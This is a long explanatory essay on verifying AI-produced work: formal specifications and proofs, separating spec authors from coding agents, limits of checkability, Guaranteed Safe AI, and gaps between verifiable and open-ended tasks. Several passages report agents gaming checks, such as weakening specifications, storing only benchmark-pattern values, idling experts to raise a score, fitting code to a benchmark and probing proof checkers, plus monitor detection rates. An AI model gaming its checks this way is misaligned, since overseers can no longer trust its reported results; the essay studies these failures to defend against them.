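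It also matters who writes the specification. An agent that writes both the specification and the code can make its task easier by weakening the specification, and even the gaps that models leave by accident are hard to find. *GenDB-V* (Lao and Trummer, 2026) describes a system in which agents write fast database engines and prove them correct in Verus, but don't write the specification. Before the agents start, an ordinary program translates each query and the database's declared rules into a formal specification. The agents can't edit the specification files or the function through which users call the engine, and a separate process runs the verifier. Lao and Trummer chose this arrangement because an agent doing the translation might drop a condition or restrict the permitted inputs.

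The agents produced verified code for all 28 types of query in the experiment. A rival system that also uses language models, but relies on tests, gave wrong answers for 16 of the 28. This is good evidence for the whole arrangement, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of separate authors, because the rival also lacked proofs. Measuring that benefit would require an experiment in which agents prove their code against specifications they wrote themselves.

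A separate reviewer gives weaker protection than a separate source of information. Krentsel and colleagues point out that several reviewers who read the same requirements can overlook the same omission. Reviewers are also unreliable at spotting cheats in large projects. Zhong and colleagues used language models as monitors, which caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on short contest problems but only 42% to 65% of those on the SWE-bench tasks.

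### What a formal proof changes

Tests leave a third gap, which Krentsel and colleagues call the evaluation gap, because a program may violate a written requirement on inputs that nobody tried. A sound proof closes this gap, which removes many opportunities for cheating. For example, a program that only stores the answers to ten tests can't be proved to sort every list.

A proof against the right specification would also have helped with the key-value store. Suppose the postcondition is that, for every possible key and value, reading a key returns the last value written under it. The agent's program can't meet this, because users may store values that no seed produces. But the program passes if the precondition states that all values follow the benchmark's pattern. And if the specification doesn't mention power failures, optimisation for speed favours a version that can be formally verified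 but keeps everything in temporary memory, and so loses it when the machine restarts.

Sometimes the loophole is in the requirement itself. Krentsel and colleagues mention an optimiser that had to balance the load between the "experts" in an AI model, separate parts that each handle some of the work. It improved its score by giving some experts no work. Neither testing on more data nor proving that the program achieved that score would have helped, because the score didn't require every expert to take part.

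For a few narrow tasks, it is possible to close all three gaps. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. It has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and everyone agrees on the right result for each. If the only requirement is that the sums are right, no unwanted circuit can pass. If the circuit's speed or power consumption also matters, the specification has to cover that too.

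Proofs can make it safer to let agents optimise aggressively. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how agents repeatedly rewrote lean-zip, the verified compression library, to make it faster. They could keep a change only if Lean still accepted the proof that decompression returns the original file. In one benchmark, the result compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 for a library written in Rust, although other libraries were faster still. The proof requirement prevents agents from gaining speed by corrupting data, but it doesn't limit memory use, and lean-zip used more memory.

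GenDB-V shows the same shift to the part without a proof. Its specifications covered the answers to queries, while a benchmark measured speed. The first versions of the code gave correct answers on every database but were fast mainly on the one the agents had optimised for. On databases built to expose such weaknesses, the code was very slow in 79% of runs, and on 29 databases that Lao and Trummer had created independently, it was very slow in 24%. They then had the agents look for databases that slowed the code down and revise both the code and its proofs. The revised code had a lower total running time than DuckDB and Umbra, the two established systems in the comparison, on both sets of databases.

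Thomas Neumann, who developed Umbra, still objected that much of the reported speed came from fitting the code to the benchmark. According to the blog post *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026), the code uses the way the benchmark's data generator numbers its rows to calculate where a matching row is instead of searching for it. The code checks that the pattern holds, so its answers are right on any database, but it is fastest on data from that generator. Neumann has a stake in the comparison, but his objection doesn't contradict any proof in GenDB-V, because none of them was about speed.

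An agent under enough pressure may also search for faults in the proof checker itself. The Collatz "disproof" showed that this is possible. The risk is smaller than the risk from gaps in the specification, because developers can repair a checker once for everyone, while each new task needs a new specification.

Many tasks have no exact specification, so developers often use another language model as the verifier. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, ranks such verifiers below executable tests because a model can learn to exploit them. Some developers harden these verifiers by having one model look for ways to fool them and another fix each weakness the first finds. This lowers q for the known tricks, but nobody can prove that q is zero. The survey also cites work in which agreement with the truth dropped sharply once a program could no longer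 check the reward.

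## Answers that no specification can certify

More work on the specification wouldn't make the answers to some questions checkable. The specification may be exact but too hard to check answers against, it may concern more than one answer, or it may refer to people and physical events that nobody can describe exactly.

### What no algorithm can decide

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a tool that can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly. Such a tool would remove the need to check sorted lists one by one. The theorem applies to every property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack. Properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, are still easy to decide.

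The proof builds on Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program s and input x, whether s stops on x. Suppose the tool existed. We could then write a new program that runs s on x, ignores the result, and sorts its own input. This program sorts correctly if s stops on x and never returns a list otherwise. Checking this program with the tool would therefore show whether s stops on x, for any s and x, which contradicts Turing's result.

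People can still prove that particular programs are correct. But *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* points out that any sound automatic method can give only approximate results, so it must leave some correct programs unproved. Programmers can usually avoid this limit by choosing a program whose correctness they can explain and writing the proof alongside it.

The same limit applies to certificates. If the question is whether a program ever crashes, a crashing input certifies a "yes", but no proof system can certify every correct "no". If one could, a computer could search for a crashing input and a proof at the same time. One search would eventually succeed, so the computer could decide for every program whether it ever crashes, which no algorithm can do.

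More capable AI doesn't remove such limits. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan identify a conflict between three strictly defined goals. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it always does at least as well as a person.

An argument like Turing's shows how the goals can conflict. Let P be a program that queries the system about whether P ever stops. If the system answers "it stops", P runs forever. If the system answers "it runs forever" or gives no answer, P stops. An accurate system must give no answer, because either answer would be false. So P stops, and anyone who trusts the system's accuracy can work this out, although the system can't give that answer. Few useful questions refer to the system that answers them,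 so this gap matters little in practice.

### Answers without a short certificate

A schedule that finishes a set of jobs in ten days proves that ten days are enough. Certifying that nine days are too few is harder. If the jobs can be divided freely, the multipliers from a linear program can often prove it. If each job has to stay on one machine without interruption, no known kind of certificate is short for every set of jobs. The same is true of certificates that a formula has no solution.

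Nobody has proved that short certificates for these answers are impossible, either. If P equals NP, which is still an open question, every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and a checker could settle these questions quickly without a certificate. OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, removing the usual basis for the claim, often made in older texts, that these problems take exponential time.

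Some questions need a rule as their certificate. Suppose a factory wants to know whether it can meet a deadline no matter which deliveries arrive late. One plan isn't enough, because each combination of late deliveries may need a different plan. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* gives the general form of such a question, which is whether for every x there is a y that makes φ(x, y) true. The certificate is a function F that produces a suitable y from each x, with a proof that φ(x, F(x)) is always true. For three deliveries, F can be a list of eight plans. For 40, there are over a trillion combinations, so F has to be a compact rule, which may not exist.

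A Monte Carlo algorithm uses random numbers and has a small chance of giving a wrong answer. According to McConnell and colleagues, such algorithms are hard to certify deterministically. For example, a program can compare two long algebraic expressions by evaluating both at random points. If the values differ at some point, that point certifies that the expressions are different. If the values agree at every point tried, the program reports that the expressions are equal, but the only evidence it can supply is the list of points. A checker can confirm that the values agree at those points, but they might differ elsewhere.

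If the answer "equal" also had a certificate, the user could rerun the program until the checker accepted, and would never accept a wrong answer. Only the running time would depend on chance, which would make this a Las Vegas algorithm. Adding certificates to a Monte Carlo algorithm therefore means finding a Las Vegas algorithm for the same problem, which can be much harder. Without one, users can still repeat the random test themselves, as with Freivalds' check.

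### Requirements that compare several runs

A postcondition ψ(x, y) concerns one input and one output, but some requirements, called hyperproperties, concern how a program's runs compare. Secrecy is the standard example. A login page should reveal nothing about a stored password except whether the guess was right. A tester can check this by entering the same wrong guess in two runs with different stored passwords. If the replies differ, the page leaks information, but matching replies don't rule out a leak that another pair of passwords would expose.

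The reply may also leak the password through its timing. If the program compares the guess with the password letter by letter and stops at the first difference, it takes slightly longer to reject a guess with the right first letter. An attacker who can measure this finds the letters one at a time. For a password of eight lower-case letters, that takes at most 8 · 26 = 208 guesses, while there are about 209 billion possible passwords. The specification therefore has to treat the response time as part of the output. A verifier can prove secrecy by showing that two copies of the program, with the same guess and different unknown passwords, return the same reply after the same number of steps.

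Checking for fairness can mean comparing two cases or thousands. Suppose a bank lends to everyone who earns more than a certain amount, and 60 of 100 male applicants and 45 of 100 female applicants qualify. Two applicants who differ only in sex always get the same decision, so the bank meets one common definition of fairness. It fails another, which requires equal approval rates for men and women. No single decision violates the second definition, so a checker needs the records of all 200 applicants, and somebody still has to choose between the two definitions.

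### Programs that keep running

A traffic-light controller is supposed to run forever, so it has no final answer to check. Its specification instead describes the whole sequence of events, called a trace. It might require that crossing roads never have a green light at the same time, and that every waiting car eventually gets a green light.

A runtime monitor is a program that follows these events as they occur. It can detect two green lights at once, and if it sits between the controller and the lights, it can turn them all red instead. It can never detect a violation of the requirement that a waiting car eventually gets a green light, because a car that has waited an hour might still get one. Engineers can solve this by requiring a green light within two minutes, which a monitor can check with a clock.

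| Requirement | What a check has to examine | Can a monitor detect a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| The program answers within a second | one run and a clock | yes, after a second |
| The reply doesn't depend on the password | at least two runs | only by running a second copy |
| The bank approves equal shares of men and women | all decisions in a period | yes, at the end of the period |
| Crossing roads never both have a green light | every moment of the trace | yes, immediately |
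| Every waiting car eventually gets a green light | the whole endless trace | no |

*Program Correctness through Self-Certification* notes that runtime monitoring works on large distributed systems but concentrates on particular faults, such as two threads changing the same data in an uncontrolled order. Even a perfect monitor can only confirm that nothing has gone wrong so far.

A proof can also cover a program's future behavior, using the same tools as a proof about a loop. With traffic lights, an invariant shows that two crossing roads never have green lights at the same time. A falling quantity, such as the number of light changes left before a car's turn, shows that the car eventually gets its turn.

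If the controller has finitely many states, a model checker can explore them all automatically. If it finds a violation, it returns a trace as a certificate. For a car that waits forever, this trace ends in a loop in which other roads keep taking turns. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes how to extract a proof from the search when there is no violation, so that users needn't trust the model checker. The main obstacle is the number of states, which exceeds a trillion with 40 components that can each be on or off.

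### Requirements about the world

"Take two ibuprofen tablets" is reasonable advice for many people with a headache but dangerous for someone who is allergic to the drug. A checker that has only the question and the advice can't tell whether the person asking is allergic. The requirement that advice do no harm concerns what happens after someone follows it.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to specify and verify such outcomes. It has three components:

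- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't.

A simple example is a delivery robot whose world model includes three assumptions: the robot travels at up to 1 metre per second, it stops within a second of braking, and pedestrians move at up to 3 metres per second in any direction. The specification is that the robot never moves while someone is within a metre of it. If the robot moves only when nobody is within 5 metres, and brakes as soon as someone is, then it and the pedestrian can get at most 1 + 3 = 4 metres closer in the second before it stops. The pedestrian is still at least a metre away, so the robot meets the specification.

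This proof covers every movement within the speed limit without predicting where anyone will walk. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way when a precise model isn't available. But the proof doesn't hold for a cyclist at 6 metres per second, or for a robot that needs more than a second to stop on ice.

They also show how doubts about the world model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that is safe according to the model is actually safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is one in a million and the robot takes one step per second. The guaranteed probability of safety is then 99.6% for an hour but less than 3% for 1,000 hours. The proof can't establish a higher figure, although the robot may be much safer because an error in the model doesn't always cause an accident.

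Each component can be weak or strong:

| Component | Weakest form | Intermediate form | Strongest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | none | causal models that experts have audited | none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | none | hand-written rules for a few limited properties | everything that people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier | no measurable guarantee | an automated search for failures | a proof short enough for people to read |

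Dalrymple and colleagues consider the search for failures too weak for a strong guarantee.

The specification itself is often hard to write. For a chatbot that should never give harmful advice, "harm" has disputed borderline cases, and whether advice is harmful depends on facts about each user's life. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking this requires a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may stop matching harm once developers optimise for it. Specifying the whole system instead of one component sometimes helps. Nobody can write down exactly which camera images show a pedestrian, but "the car hits nobody" is easy to state in terms of the positions of the car and the people around it.

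Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They add that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This last argument is the weakest, because such a system might use a model that nobody else can inspect. They admit that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when the model has to include human behaviour.

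### What researchers have built since 2024

The parts of the proposal that concern software have advanced most. One of its examples was using AI to translate programs into another language, with a proof that the translation is correct. Breitner has since done something close to this with the Rust version of his Lean checker. Another hope in the paper was that AI would take over much of the specialised work of writing proofs, and Claude's 180 million lines about open-source libraries suggest that it can.

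World models have changed less. Learned models that people can analyse formally are still a vision in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026). The paper cites some of the necessary pieces, including methods that measure how much accuracy a model loses by simplifying its environment. Accurate prediction also isn't enough. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or the execution of an action. For instance, if the delivery robot's camera image is two seconds old, even a perfect forecast from that image can lead to a collision.

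### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson argues that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats are unachievable in the near term. He criticises Dalrymple and colleagues, as well as an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that made bolder claims.

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, which protected the mission from certain bugs but didn't guarantee a safe landing. Dickson cites figures that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounted for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%. Self-driving cars also contain verified parts, but no car comes with a proof that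 it won't crash.

Biology is even harder to model. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence can't harm anyone would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its initial state, and Google's map of just one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* says such proofs would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

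A reader of Dickson's essay replied that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues had made. They had suggested DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating anyone's body. The machine's software could compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, and a verifier could prove that the software never accepts a matching order.

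The reply is right about the narrower claim that a sequence isn't on the list, which is an ordinary specification of an input and an output. But that claim protects people less, because the list can't include a pathogen that nobody knows about, and someone might order harmless-looking pieces from several machines and join them. Dickson's objection still applies to the broader claim that a sequence is harmless.

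Dickson also asks how a user can know that the machine on the desk is the one the proof describes. The machine may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and with a chatbot, the user never sees it. He concludes that guarantees about physical systems would need intensive, continuous inspections. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss hardware that erases its secret keys if someone tampers with it, which would reduce this problem. For a remote chatbot, a SNARK could prove which model produced a reply, although such proofs are still slow for large models.

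He expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help enough with models and specifications. The evidence so far fits that view, since AI systems have produced very large proofs about software and mathematics, where the definitions are exact, but no comparable proof about a person's health or a political decision.

### The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks

Automatic checks also affect what AI systems are good at, because developers can use the results for training. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks.

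Part of their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents were given the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power to produce its own paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

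The agents chose research directions much like the original researchers' but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. They also asked AI reviewers for feedback. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never accepted a draft, and they raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A complaint that a study isn't convincing gives much less guidance than a failed sorting test, which shows the programmer a list that the program got wrong.

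Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The main experiment used Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer a leading model, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same weaknesses when one task was repeated with it.

Anonymous reviewers would have avoided some of this bias, but they are unreliable checkers. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. With a check this noisy, someone can submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

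METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar pattern. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

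A task can be messy and still have a clear test of success. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention. The work involved real accounts and an outside company, but anyone could check whether the app was in the store.

Benchmarks may also overstate how well models handle ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of the longest tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's figure for its own in-house work and 41 times Google's. The benchmark estimates are extrapolations, which may account for part of the difference.

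Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that AI can be worse at hard-to-verify tasks without improving slowly at them. On a benchmark of more than a thousand conceptual arguments, models' scores have steadily approached experts' scores and would match them in the first half of 2028 if the trend continued. GPT-5.4 completed none of a set of realistic legal tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% of them by November. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-verify tasks.

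His examples are good evidence that progress on such tasks has not stalled. They are weaker evidence about questions on which experts disagree, because the benchmark of arguments uses experts' scores as its standard. Better models also don't give users a way to check individual answers. If a model's business advice is right 95% of the time instead of 70%, users have more reason to follow it, but they still can't tell which 5% is wrong.

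Users can at least check the parts of an open-ended answer that have exact rules. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment ignored a strict length limit for their papers, and both papers failed the conference's technical requirements. A few lines of code could have caught the excess length, though not the poor choice of experiments.
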